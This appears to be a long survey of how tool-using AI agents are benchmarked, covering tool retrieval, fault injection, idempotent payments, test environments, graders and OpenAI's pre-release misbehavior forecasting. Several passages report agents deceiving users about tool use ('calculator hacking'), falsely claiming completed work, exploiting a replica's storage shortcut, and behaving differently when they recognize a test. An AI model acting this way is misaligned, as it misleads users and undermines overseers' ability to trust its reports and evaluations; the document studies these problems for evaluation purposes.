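Strong recent agents still retrieve too many irrelevant tools. *Δτ-Bench* (2026) tests agents on six versions of a changing tool collection. Codex with GPT-5.5 found 90% of the relevant tools and completed 42% of the tasks, but only 20% of what it retrieved was relevant. Limiting the pool to the right tools improved results, and adding the right sequence of steps brought no further improvement.

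### Calling tools from code

Another remedy is to let the model write a program that calls the tools. The program can pass one tool's output straight to the next and return only the final answer, so long intermediate results never enter the prompt. Rai compared this with ordinary tool calls on 119 tasks in a simulated company with 42 tools. In the code version, the model could search for tools and run scripts. This version used 70% to 90% fewer tokens, but its success depended heavily on whether the tool descriptions included hints about the form of each tool's output.

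| Tasks solved | Ordinary calls | Code, no output hints | Code with output hints |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 97.5% | 99.2% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 86.6% | 66.4% | 89.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 36.1% | 16.0% | 55.5% |

Gemma and Nemotron do worse with code than with ordinary calls when they don't have the hints, and better when they do, though Gemma's 2.5-point advantage with code is not statistically significant. A script has to process a result the model has not yet seen, so it can fail if the model guesses the result's format wrong. Rai wrote the hints by hand, and the gains could be smaller on real servers, since most of the popular MCP tools that Shi and colleagues examined had no output schema. The 119 tasks also came from only 21 templates, so they provide less evidence than 119 independent tasks would.

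Both remedies are part of the harness, and a benchmark can hide their role. A benchmark that gives the agent only the tools each task needs has already done the retrieval. When a benchmark reports a large catalog but doesn't describe the search method, readers can't tell whether a failure came from the model or from a search that missed the right tool.

In Rai's development tests with 2,000 tools, the results depended heavily on how the harness selected tools and handled requests for more. On the same ten tasks, Qwen3.8-27B solved none with every tool definition in the prompt. It solved four when a small model chose the tools and the agent could request more without limit, and nine when the harness first retried with a search of the full catalog and then capped those requests at two. If a leaderboard identified the setup only as "Qwen3.8-27B, 2,000 tools", the score could accurately be 0%,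 40% or 90%.

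## Which failures appear only when tools go wrong?

The tools in most benchmarks answer at once and correctly, so an agent can score well without ever recovering from a failed call. Deployed tools are less dependable, and the right response depends on the fault:

| Fault | What the agent sees | Correct recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout while reading data | An error after a long wait | Pause and retry, then try another source |
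| Rate limit | An error, sometimes with a waiting time | Wait that long before retrying |
| Expired permission | A refusal | Renew the sign-in if the user has allowed this, or ask the user |
| Partial data | A normal-looking result with records missing | Check the expected total and fetch the rest |
| Stale data | A normal-looking result with old content | Check its date and request a fresh copy |
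| Lost reply after a write | The same timeout as above | Find out whether the change happened before retrying |
| Altered command | A wrong result or a misleading error | Check the effect, then send the text by a route that leaves it intact |

A harness that always retries handles only some of these failures. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Babu and Agrawal, 2026) compared recovery policies on 100 tasks with artificial faults. With one recovery attempt allowed, choosing the recovery method by fault type gave 94.0% success, replanning the whole task gave 88.2%, and retrying gave 85.3%. Babu and Agrawal wrote both the faults and the recovery rules, so the advantage of matching recovery to fault is probably smaller where faults are less predictable.

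### Lost replies and duplicate payments

Suppose an agent calls a tool to pay a landlord €200 and gets a timeout. Either the request never reached the bank, or the bank made the payment and its reply went missing. The agent sees the same error in both cases. If q is the probability of losing the request and r the probability of losing the reply, then

P(payment made, given a timeout) = (1 − q)r / (q + (1 − q)r)

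If q and r are both 1%, this is about 50%. An agent that always retries would pay the rent twice after about half of its timeouts, and one that never retries would leave it unpaid after about half.

The problem disappears if the operation is idempotent, meaning that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a meeting's date to Friday is idempotent, but sending €200 is not. A payment service can fix this with an idempotency key, a unique identifier that the caller sends with every attempt at the same payment. The service stores the outcome under that key and, if the key arrives again, returns the stored outcome without making a second payment.

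Each payment needs one idempotency key that stays the same across retries, so that the service can recognize a repeated request. If the harness creates a new key for every tool call, its own automatic retries are safe, but a retry that the model decides on can repeat the payment. If the service doesn't support these keys, the agent should check recent payments before trying again, and ask the user if it is still unclear whether the payment went through. MCP servers can mark a tool as safe to repeat, but many leave out such optional annotations.

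### Commands that change on the way

A shell command passes through several programs before it takes effect. The harness writes it out, a wrapper hands it to the shell, the shell interprets it, and the operating system passes the resulting arguments to the target program, which interprets them again. Each step can alter the text. For example, `console.log("test")` can arrive as `console.log(test)`, which prints the value of a variable instead of the word "test". A step can also cut off long text or split one argument into two.

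Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, tested whether 47,828 shell commands kept their meaning when they reached the receiving program. Claude Code and Codex had run these commands on Windows for six developers at one company. Rerunning the commands would be unsafe, so the researchers replaced the receiving program with one that only reports what it receives. They used the original program's parser to decide whether the meaning had changed.

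Claude Code's Bash tool changed 12.0% of the commands that contained code, escape sequences or long text. When the change affected backslashes, the wrong action ran without any reported error in 80.7% of cases. Only about a quarter of all recorded commands could be changed in this way, so the overall rate is much lower. Some causes are specific to Windows, so these figures are a poor guide to agents on Linux. But all ten harnesses that Yang and colleagues measured altered at least one command.

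Transcripts don't show this kind of fault, because they record the command the model wrote and the result, but not the text that reached the tool. When the production failures were judged from transcripts, 95.1% were blamed on the model, although the path had caused more than half of them. Anyone who explains benchmark failures by reading transcripts could make the same mistake.

### Injecting faults

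Fault injection lets researchers study faults without waiting for an outage. A program between the harness and the tools returns an error or an altered result for certain calls. Researchers then know what went wrong and can expose every agent to the same fault.

In *ReliabilityBench*, Gupta (2026) tested two older models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on 20 tasks from scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping while making tool calls fail at random. At the medium setting, 17.5% of calls fail. Agents succeeded in 98.75% of runs when all the faults were timeouts and in 93.75% when all were rate limits. Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most damage, but each figure comes from 80 runs, so the difference is 79 successes against 75 and could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.21).

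Timeouts are easy to handle in this test because each call fails independently, with probability 0.175. Three attempts in a row all fail about 0.5% of the time (0.175³). In a real outage, failures cluster, so three quick retries may all fail.

The injector in ReliabilityBench also returns its timeout message without running the tool, so retrying after a timeout is always safe. The benchmark therefore doesn't penalize an agent that would pay the landlord twice when the first payment went through but the reply was lost. To test that case, the injector would have to run the tool and discard the reply, and the grader would have to count the payments.

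### Visible and silent faults

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, built ToolMaze to compare faults that produce an error message with silent faults, where the result has the right format but wrong content, such as a negative stock count. Each type can either clear after one call or persist, which makes four kinds of fault. The agent should retry after a temporary fault. If the fault persists, it should find another route, or stop if there is none. ToolMaze has 400 tasks and 270 simulated tools. Each task runs once without faults and once with each kind of fault, and every model gets the same faulty response.

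These are the average recovery rates of nine models that had received a warning about possible faults:

| | Fault clears after one call | Fault persists |
|---|---:|---:|
| Visible error | 81.4% | 38.1% |
| Silent fault | 27.7% | 17.6% |

Agents recover reliably only when they get an error message and a retry fixes the problem. They do much worse if either condition is missing.

The warning, which also outlined recovery strategies, raised completion rates considerably. When there were no faults, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77.0% of tasks. With a brief silent fault, it completed 5.75% without the warning and 27.75% with it. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 6.75% to 43.25%. Much of the weakness therefore seems to be that agents don't look for faults unless told to. However, Zhu and colleagues used the warning only on tasks with faults, so we don't know whether it also makes agents distrust correct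 results.

Some of the failures may come from ToolMaze's own harness. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) reports that when a model wrote several tool calls in one reply, the harness ran only the first but kept the whole reply in the history. The model then continued as if the other calls had run.

An agent has to recover from a fault as well as notice it. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) describes a program that compares each tool result with patterns from fault-free runs, such as a value that is always positive. If a result breaks a pattern, the program adds a warning and a list of tools that might help. This raised completion on ToolMaze's silent faults from 10.9% to 28.1% across four models. With the warning alone, the gain disappeared.

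One result in *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) seems to conflict with ToolMaze. Of the five kinds of tool fault it tested, calls that failed outright did the most damage, more than incorrect or misleading output. The paper tested 24 models on existing benchmarks, with faults in the tools or in the user's messages, and accuracy fell by 20.8% on average. Faulty tools did more harm than faulty messages. GPT-5.2, for example, scored 81% on τ²-bench, a successor to tau-bench, without faults, 72% with faulty messages and 61% with faulty tools.

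The results may conflict because some errors persist after a retry. ToolMaze's agents also recovered from only 38.1% of visible errors when a retry didn't help. AgentNoiseBench has a language model write the faults, using instructions tuned to lower another model's score as far as possible while leaving the tasks solvable. Such tuning would favor errors that keep a tool unavailable. The tuning also makes AgentNoiseBench a stress test, so the 20.8% is not an estimate of what agents lose in normal use.

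### Finding the earliest cause

An early mistake often shows up later as a different one. If an agent picks an air-quality tool to answer a question about the weather, it will also fill in the wrong arguments, and a simple grader may report only the argument error. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) divides a tool call into four stages: selecting a tool, grounding in its schema (understanding what the tool and its parameters mean), filling in the arguments, and handling the output. It separately records whether the whole task succeeded.

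The grader first identifies the symptom by checking, in order, for a call, a valid format, an existing tool, the right tool, all required arguments, correct values and a successful execution. Each kind of injected change has a list of errors it should cause directly and a list of errors that can follow from those. If the symptom is on the second list, the grader works back to the earliest stage that could have produced it.

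To check these diagnoses, Zheng and colleagues took 98 failures and asked whether correcting the diagnosed error would have let the agent complete the task. It would have in 71 cases, but 48 of those contained only one error, so correcting it was bound to work. The 28 cases with a chain of errors are better evidence, and correcting the earliest error was enough in 23 of them. The other 22 cases had several independent errors, and correcting one was never enough.

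The diagnoses can also help identify a remedy. When unclear tool names led GPT-5.4-mini to choose the wrong tool, adding clearer names raised its successes from 21 to 30 out of 30. When changes to the user's request caused the failures, the diagnosis was again tool selection. As expected from that diagnosis, extra instructions about filling in arguments left successes at 21 out of 30.

Across seven models, success depended heavily on what had changed:

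| What changed | Average success |
|---|---:|
| Nothing | 97.9% |
| Tool names and descriptions | 91.8% |
| The user's request | 77.3% |
| Execution (timeouts, unavailable tools, unclear status) | 68.8% |
| The tool's output | 45.5% |

The last figure probably understates the models' ability. It averages four parts, one of which removes evidence from the output, and models succeeded on only 14.2% of the tasks in that part. A human checker could recover the answer, at least partly, from 7 of 20 outputs with the most severe damage. Only the original answer is scored as correct, so an agent that correctly reports that the data are missing will fail. Without this part, the average would be about 56%, still the lowest in the table.

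ToolRobustBench covers single calls to local tools, with no rate limits, logins or lasting side effects. It therefore tests whether a model can interpret a fault, but not whether an agent can repair the consequences over a long task.

### Consistency and robustness

An agent may fail a task it passed yesterday because a tool broke, or because the agent varies from run to run. Rabanser and colleagues measure these separately. For consistency, they run each task five times with nothing changed. If p is the share of runs that succeed, the task's score is

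consistency = (2p − 1)²

Five successes in five runs give a consistency of 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Five failures also give 1, so a consistent agent may still perform poorly. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the least accurate of the 15 agents succeeds on 16.7% of tasks but has a consistency of 0.80.

In a robustness test with injected faults, 11 of the 15 agents keep at least 97% of their normal accuracy. Consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87. These results suggest that agents cope well with broken tools and that their variability is the bigger problem.

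But very few of the faults reach the agent. The injector selects 20% of calls, then retries each of them up to three times itself, with success probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. If the code follows the published pseudocode, the share of calls on which the agent sees a fault is

0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.1%

A run of 20 calls would then have only about a one-in-three chance of hitting a fault. At least 90% of the faults are also visible, such as timeouts and server errors, which ToolMaze found to be the easiest kind when they pass quickly. So the high scores don't contradict ToolMaze's poor results on silent faults.

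Princeton has since added GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. All four are clearly more accurate than earlier models, but overall reliability, which combines consistency, robustness and how well agents predict their own success, has improved much less. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are no more reliable than their predecessors. The newest of these models is from May 2026, so the results may not hold for current models.

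The update also corrected an error in the consistency formula. The old formula gave a task zero unless all five runs agreed, so the consistency figures in the first preprint are too low.

### Are injected faults realistic?

Gupta and Rabanser and colleagues set their mixtures of faults by hand. A skeptic could object that fault injection only replaces the artificial assumption that tools never fail with an equally artificial one, that they fail at whatever rate the researcher picked.

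The objection matters little for comparing how two agents recover from the same fault, but a great deal for predicting how often an agent will fail in use. Suppose that 10% of tasks meet a brief visible error and 1% meet a brief silent fault. At ToolMaze's recovery rates, agents would fail to recover in about 1.9% + 0.7% = 2.6% of tasks. If the two frequencies were swapped, the same agents would fail to recover in about 7.4%.

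Real logs can supply these frequencies, but few researchers have published any. Yang and colleagues did so for altered commands. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes 22 incidents from eight weeks of running a personal-assistant agent with about 40 scheduled jobs. In one, a logging fault saved an error page where the agent expected news, and the agent sent the user a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that had never happened. The incidents went unnoticed for 13 hours to 60 days, and a person reading the output caught about 70% of the failures.

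The incidents Wu studied are good evidence that silent faults happen in practice and can last a long time. We can't estimate from them how common silent faults are, because Wu included only incidents with a silent phase, all from one system.

Panthi and Abdelfattah used Wu's incidents to test their own method on more realistic faults. An audit had found that their program detected 79.6% of ToolMaze's silent faults. It detected 46% of faults from eight new types based on the incidents. Agents completed no more tasks with the program than without it, although a team relying on the ToolMaze result alone would have expected a gain. The person who wrote the new faults had not seen the patterns the program looks for, so could not have tailored the faults to them.

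## How closely can a test environment reproduce production?

The tools and data in a test environment can differ from those in production just as much as the faults can. Benchmark designers have four main ways to supply tools. They can connect the agent to live services, run isolated copies of real software, build replicas by hand, or have a language model imitate the tools.

| Source of tools | How the tester resets it | What a grader can check | What is lost |
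|---|---|---|---|
| Live service | Undoes each change in a test account, if the service allows it | Whatever the service shows, against answers that may be out of date | Repeatability, and the user's own data |
| Isolated copy | Reloads a saved state | The complete final state | Other users, outages and new data |
| Hand-built replica | Clears the stored changes | The complete state at every step | Any feature the builders left out |
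| Imitation by a model | Reloads the simulator's data | Whatever state the simulator keeps | Any rule of the real service that the model gets wrong |

Many benchmarks combine these methods.

### Live services

*DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) contains tasks created on 121 live MCP servers. An agent pursued a goal on the servers, and a language model turned each successful run into a task with a list of the effects that any solution must produce. About 88% of the tasks require an agent to read live data. The rest require it to change something on a server, so those servers have to run in a sandbox, a closed environment where the changes do no harm.

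To see how quickly live data makes an answer key obsolete, 246 of the recorded runs were repeated. Of the 938 calls that completed, only 33% reproduced the recorded effect exactly. Nearly all the others succeeded but returned something different, and 0.4% failed because of a changed schema or missing data. Another 320 calls failed for unknown reasons. If all of those faults were permanent, about 26% of all calls would have broken.

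The rate also depended on the subject. Servers for software developers reproduced 90% of effects, while servers that search scholarly or government sources reproduced 19% to 25%. A score from live servers would therefore depend on the test date and the mix of topics. An agent can usually still do the task after the results change, such as searching for recent papers after new ones appear, but a grader that checks for last month's papers will mark its answer wrong.

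Kamiński and colleagues therefore scored the models on recorded runs. An agent gets the recorded response if its call is close enough to a recorded one, and an error otherwise. Every model then faces the same environment, and nothing needs to be reset. But an agent can fail by taking a valid route that the recorded run didn't. The answer key lists interchangeable tools for 15.5% of the required tool calls, but an alternative works in replay only if the recorded run also used it. In the calendar example, an agent that sensibly checked whether Ana was free on Friday would get an error if the recorded agent hadn't checked.

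The benchmark tested 24 models on 750 tasks and counted a task as solved only if all three attempts succeeded. Qwen3.7-Max did best with 51.2%, and 31% of the tasks were not solved by any model. These scores are lower bounds on what agents could do with the live tools. The test also included only small models from OpenAI and Anthropic. But it was easier than real use in one way, because the harness always offered the tools a task needed, plus some distractors. When agents had to find the tools in the full catalog of 1,168, accuracy fell by 16 to 23 points.

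### Isolated copies of real software

*MCPMark* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses real software with prepared data. Its 127 tasks cover five MCP servers. The file system, PostgreSQL database and web browser run locally, while the tasks for GitHub and Notion, a program for notes and documents, use the companies' official online services. Only part of the benchmark therefore tests agents on isolated copies.

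Each task starts from one of 38 prepared states, such as a code repository with a realistic history. After the run, a script checks the final state, and the environment is then reset. In one task, the agent had to update an online résumé in Notion and ended by reporting "All set." It failed the check because it had added only one new skill instead of the required three, and a block of text was missing. The scripts average 210 lines, and experts spent three to five hours on each task, or roughly 380 to 640 hours on the whole benchmark.

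GPT-5 did best, solving 52.6% of tasks on a single attempt and 33.9% on all four attempts. The models tested date from 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about current agents. GPT-5 solved 76% of the database tasks but only 42% of the Notion tasks. Wu and colleagues found that models generally did better on local software, and suggest this is because developers can more easily collect training data for it. But the tasks also differed between services, and GPT-5 did slightly worse with the local browser (43%) than with GitHub (48%).

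Even when a test uses the real service, the agent's tools depend on which MCP server connects to it. Over four runs of 23 GitHub tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded in 15 of 92 attempts (16.3%) with the official server and 29 of 92 (31.5%) with one from the company KlavisAI. The Notion results showed a similar gap, 21.4% against 34.8%. The gap was smaller for PostgreSQL, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored only 6 points higher with the best alternative than with the official server, a difference of about five attempts in 84. A company that uses a different server from the benchmark's may therefore get quite different results with the same underlying software.

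An isolated copy also has no other users changing it while the agent works. In a real repository, a colleague might merge a conflicting change between the agent's first call and its last. A test designer could script such an event, but few saved states would include one by default.

### Toolathlon and MCP-Atlas today

Scores on two other benchmarks with real software have risen a lot. *The Tool Decathlon* (Li et al., 2026) introduced Toolathlon, a set of 108 tasks, of which the best model at the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5, completed 38.6%. In July 2026, Anthropic reported 80.6% for Claude Opus 5. Part of the increase may come from Toolathlon-Verified, a revised version for which the benchmark's creators reviewed the prompts, answers and graders.

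Claude Opus 5's failures were concentrated in certain tasks. It solved 79 of the 108 tasks (73.1%) on all three attempts, never solved 14, and had mixed results on the other 15.

To keep the test environment stable, Anthropic fixed the financial data to a snapshot so that prices would not change between runs. One grader still checked for a repository's old name, and Anthropic left this fault in place because it affected all models equally. Anthropic's scores for two earlier models were about 3 points above those on the public leaderboard. Anthropic attributes the gap to attempts in which the leaderboard's harness produced no run, which the leaderboard counts as failures. This happened in 11 of 324 attempts for Claude Opus 4.8.

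*MCP-Atlas* (2026) has 1,000 tasks that require several calls to real MCP servers. Scale AI, which built it, loads fixed data into the databases and document stores. For searches and other outside information, it asks only questions whose answers don't change, such as Microsoft's share price at its 1986 IPO. This makes the benchmark repeatable but leaves out questions about today's prices. The grader checks factual claims in the final answer, but not changes to records.

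By October 2026, Muse Spark 1.1 led the MCP-Atlas leaderboard with 88.1%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 87.2% and Claude Opus 5 with 85.8%. The margins of error are about 2 points, so the order of the top two is uncertain. Some of the rise in scores since launch comes from changes to the test. In April 2026, Scale AI upgraded the grading model, added retries for temporary tool errors, and replaced a limit of 20 turns with one of 100 tool calls. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 62.3% under the old rules and 69.8% under the new ones. The retries probably make the scores a fairer measure of the model, but they remove some of the faults an agent would face in production.

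### Hand-built replicas

A replica gives the designer control over everything, including the date and time. *REAL* (Garg, Caples and colleagues, 2025) provides working imitations of 11 popular websites, such as "Omnizon" for Amazon and "GoCalendar" for Google Calendar. The products, prices, messages and dates never change. The browser stores whatever the agent does, and the tester can erase it by visiting a special address on the site.

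For the 112 tasks, a program compares the stored data before and after the run and passes the agent only if every required value matches exactly. A language model grades written answers. The designer can also turn on slow responses or specific errors, such as a failure to find a driver on the imitation of Uber. A tester can't produce such an error on demand on the real site.

The best model in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed 41.1% of the tasks. Agents on these sites start out logged in and never face a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep automated programs out, so an agent that scored 100% could still fail to log in to the real site. Only the agent's actions change anything on the replicas, so nobody else can book the last room while the agent compares prices.

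A replica can also offer shortcuts that the original doesn't. Garg and colleagues let agents run their own code in the page, and the page stores its data in the browser, so an agent could in principle write the expected booking into storage without using the website. On the real Airbnb, the booking has to reach the company's servers.

A benchmark with simulated tools can still be hard. AutomationBench, from the automation company Zapier, places agents in a simulated company with 47 apps, where they must find the right operations and follow layered business rules. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 26.0% on it, far below its scores on Toolathlon and MCP-Atlas. The kind of work and the strictness of grading can evidently affect a score more than whether the software is real.

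### Simulators written by a language model

Building replicas by hand is slow, and personal apps are hard to test because each account contains private data. For *MCP-Persona*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) had a language model write simulators for 12 servers that connect to apps such as Slack, Instagram and the office platform Lark. They first made real calls from test accounts and recorded the responses. They also sent deliberately faulty calls, with missing fields or impossible values, to learn when each tool rejects a request and what error it returns. The model then used these records to write a Python program for each tool. The programs keep users, messages and calendar events in a shared data file, so a later call can find an event that an earlier one created. The tester resets the environment by reloading that file.

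To check the result, they compared the simulators with 50 recorded calls to Lark, half successful and half failed. For each call, they gave the simulator the same starting data that the real service had.

| Simulator built from | Accepted valid calls | Rejected invalid calls | Correct overall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Documentation only | 12 of 25 | 17 of 25 | 58% |
| Documentation and recorded calls | 23 of 25 | 24 of 25 | 94% |

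A simulator based only on the documentation would therefore have rejected about half of an agent's correct calls. Recordings help so much because documentation often leaves out some of a tool's rules and errors.

A simulator that correctly accepts or rejects 94% of calls has about a 54% chance (0.94¹⁰) of getting ten in a row right, if errors are independent. The 94% estimate comes from only 50 calls, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 84% to 98%, and the check covered only one of the 12 apps. It also measured whether the call succeeded, which is easier to reproduce than the exact content of the response.

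Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best average score in the main comparison, earning 38.7% of the available credit across the benchmark's 173 tasks. It earned more than 80% of the credit on only about one task in ten. Most of the models tested were from 2025, so newer ones might do much better.

A language model can also answer each tool call itself, without writing a program first. This works for tools that nobody has simulated before, but the model may contradict its earlier answers. If its answers show that a file exists and later that it doesn't, the agent may fail because of that inconsistency rather than its own mistake. Programs like those in *MCP-Persona* avoid this by storing the state in one place.

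### Forecasting behavior from old conversations

The benchmarks above don't measure how well their scores predict results in production. OpenAI has run the most direct test of such a prediction, using data from before and after its models' release. It forecast how often a new model would misbehave, for example by deceiving a user about its use of a tool, but not how many tasks the model would complete.

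*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to forecast how often a new model will misbehave after release. The researchers take a random sample of real conversations with the current model and cut each one off after a message from the user. The new model writes the next response. Another model checks these responses for 20 kinds of misbehavior, and the share of responses showing each kind is the forecast. After the release, the researchers run the same checks on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates with the forecast.

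The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, all with ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their data. The sample leaves out business customers, the programming agent Codex, and conversations with attached files, so it represents chat much better than it represents agents. The researchers fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before they looked at the production results, although they had improved the method after that model's release.

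### How good the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual test, a collection of difficult prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. Both methods gave forecasts in 13 cases where a behavior became at least 1.5 times more or less common. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and the difficult prompts did so in 7. Random guessing would get at least 12 right about once in 600 tries, and would get about 7 right on average. The simulation's advantage over the difficult prompts is less certain because it is only five cases. Even if the methods disagreed only in those five, a sign test would give p = 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.06.

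Across 60 forecasts, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but a forecast that no rate would change might also correlate well, because some behaviors are many times more common than others. Correlation also ignores a constant bias, so it could still be 1 if every forecast were three times too low, since a factor of three is a fixed difference on a logarithmic scale. The typical size of the errors is more informative, and OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. For a true rate of 10 in 100,000 responses, an error of that size would mean a forecast of 15 or about 6.7.

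For GPT-5.4, the researchers also tested whether the simulation was better than assuming the rates would match the previous model's. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviors, but it was not significantly better overall (p = 0.66). It did better than the difficult prompts on 6 of the 9 behaviors where they could compare the two (p = 0.047).

The simulation was more accurate than the assumption of no change for 8 of the 11 behaviors whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. Looking only at the 11 favors the simulation, because the no-change forecast is by definition wrong by at least that factor on each of them. A developer also doesn't know in advance which rates will change. The method seems useful as a warning of large changes, but it could also raise false alarms about behaviors that stay the same.

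Its worst error was on "calculator hacking," in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but acts as if it had searched for information. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses from GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method. Detecting the same behavior was also one of its successes, because an automated search of the simulated responses would have found it before it reached users with GPT-5.1.

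### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because people ask the new model different things, or because the simulated environment differs from the real one. To separate these causes, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 respond to conversations from its own deployment. Let F be the original forecast, based on conversations with GPT-5.2. Let S be the simulated rate on GPT-5.4's own conversations, and P the actual rate in production. Then

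F/P = (F/S) × (S/P)

The first ratio on the right measures the effect of changed conversations, and the second the effect of the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. For calculator hacking, the environment alone must therefore have made the rate at least 21/2.5, or about 8 times, too low, so using exactly the right conversations would have left most of the error.

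Realistic requests are not enough for a tool benchmark if the surrounding system responds differently from the real one. But "environment" here includes everything except the conversations. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main fault was a difference, since fixed, between the software they used to generate the responses and the software used in production. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the error came from the tools themselves.

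Production also changes over time. The rate of the typical behavior varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than between one model and the next, although the largest changes came with new models. Updates to the system prompt may explain some of the weekly variation. Williams and colleagues suggest using the most recent conversations, but even those can't show how people will use a tool that doesn't exist yet.

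The method also misses rare events. According to OpenAI, it can't be expected to measure behaviors that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. If a behavior occurs once in ten million conversations, there is only about a 10% chance (1 − e^(−0.1)) of seeing it in a sample of a million. Developers still need tests that deliberately provoke rare and dangerous behavior.

Researchers outside OpenAI can't use its private conversations, so the team repeated the test with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts' average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. The forecasts were still right about which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper doesn't include a comparable test using public records of agents' work.

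### Whether a model can recognize a test

Some models behave differently when they recognize a test, so an environment can give misleading results even if every tool works correctly. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete records of its own runs and asked whether each came from real use or a test.

| Source of the run | Share labeled as a test |
|---|---:|
| Real conversations | 5.4% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.1% |
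| SWE-bench | 100% |
| OpenAI's private programming test | 99.5% |

The model mostly relied on obvious signs to recognize tests, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called `solution.py`. A model that can recognize a test when asked doesn't necessarily think about it while working. The model reasoned about how it was being overseen or graded 29% of the time in SWE-bench runs, compared with 0.12% in real conversations. It never explicitly wrote that its alignment was being tested. A benchmark designer could remove the obvious signs fairly easily by starting from real requests.

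### Simulating tools for programming agents

Rebuilding every repository and online service that an agent used during a run is often impractical. Letting an unreleased model use the live systems is risky because it could leak data or damage those systems. Williams and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.4 simulate the tools. They used about 120,000 Codex runs by OpenAI employees, all for which they had the complete state of the code.

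They gave the simulator four kinds of help:

- It could see the original run, so it could return the same result for the same call and reproduce temporary faults.
- It had a copy of the code from the time of the run and could execute commands there if they needed no outside access.
- It could search a database of past tool calls and responses from other conversations.
- It had read-only access to online services, so it could look up what a request would probably return without changing anything.

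The simulator combines the methods described earlier: recordings, a copy of real software, limited access to live services and a model's guesses.

To judge realism, another GPT-5.4 model compared the real and simulated versions of a run, shown in random order, and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time without the extra help and 49.5% of the time with all four kinds, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Each kind of help also raised this rate on its own.

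This shows that the simulated runs look realistic to GPT-5.4, but the judge may have missed differences that matter. GPT-5.4 also simulated the tools, so it could fail to notice its own mistakes. The agent was GPT-5.4 in the real runs and GPT-5.5 in the simulated ones. In OpenAI's tests before release, GPT-5.5 was more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories. Since the judge couldn't tell the two models' runs apart, it may not be very sensitive to changes in behavior.

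A comparison of misbehavior rates is better evidence. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.4's rates with the simulated tools were roughly within the margin of error of its rates in real use. Because the model was the same, many of its calls probably resembled the originals, and the simulator could reuse the recorded results. A new model that works differently will make more calls with no recorded counterpart, so the original run will be less useful to the simulator.

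## Can the grader be trusted when tools and tasks vary?

A realistic environment still produces a misleading score if the grader marks runs incorrectly. Grading is easiest when the agent has few tools, because the designer can foresee most of what it might do. With more tools, the agent has more correct ways to reach the goal and more ways to do damage. If an agent can carry out each of four steps with any of three tools, there are 3⁴ = 81 correct sequences, and a grader that accepts only one of them will reject the other 80.

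A stored answer can also become wrong when live data changes, as the repeated calls for DynamicMCPBench showed. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that over half the tasks in Online Mind2Web, a test on live websites, changed in some way within a year.

### Four graders and one meeting

Take the request to move tomorrow's meeting with Ana to Friday. A grader can compare the agent's calls with an expected list, check its final message, compare the calendar with the correct end state, or ask a language model to judge the run. Simple versions of these graders would probably reach the following verdicts:

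| What the agent did | Should it pass? | Call matching | Final message | Final state | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved the meeting with `manage_event`, not the expected `reschedule_event` | Yes | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Changed nothing and wrote "Moved to Friday" | No | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail, if it sees the calls |
| Moved the meeting but told the user it was on Thursday | No | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
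| Moved the meeting and added a harmless note to it | Yes | Fail | Pass | Fail, if every field must match | Pass |
| Deleted the meeting and made a new one, losing the guests' replies | No | Fail | Pass | Fail, if it compares the replies | Uncertain |

Checking the final state grades the first two runs correctly, which is why many newer benchmarks use it. But the designer has to decide which records and fields to compare, and that gets harder as the agent gets more tools. If the agent can also send email, checking only the calendar will pass a run in which the agent moved the meeting but also sent Ana an unwanted message.

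### An audit of four benchmarks

In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), three experts read 496 complete runs and decided whether the agent had done what the user asked. They disagreed with the official verdict on 92 of them (18.5%).

| Benchmark | What the grader uses | Runs | Disagreements |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| τ²-bench Retail | Final database and required statements | 112 | 9.8% |
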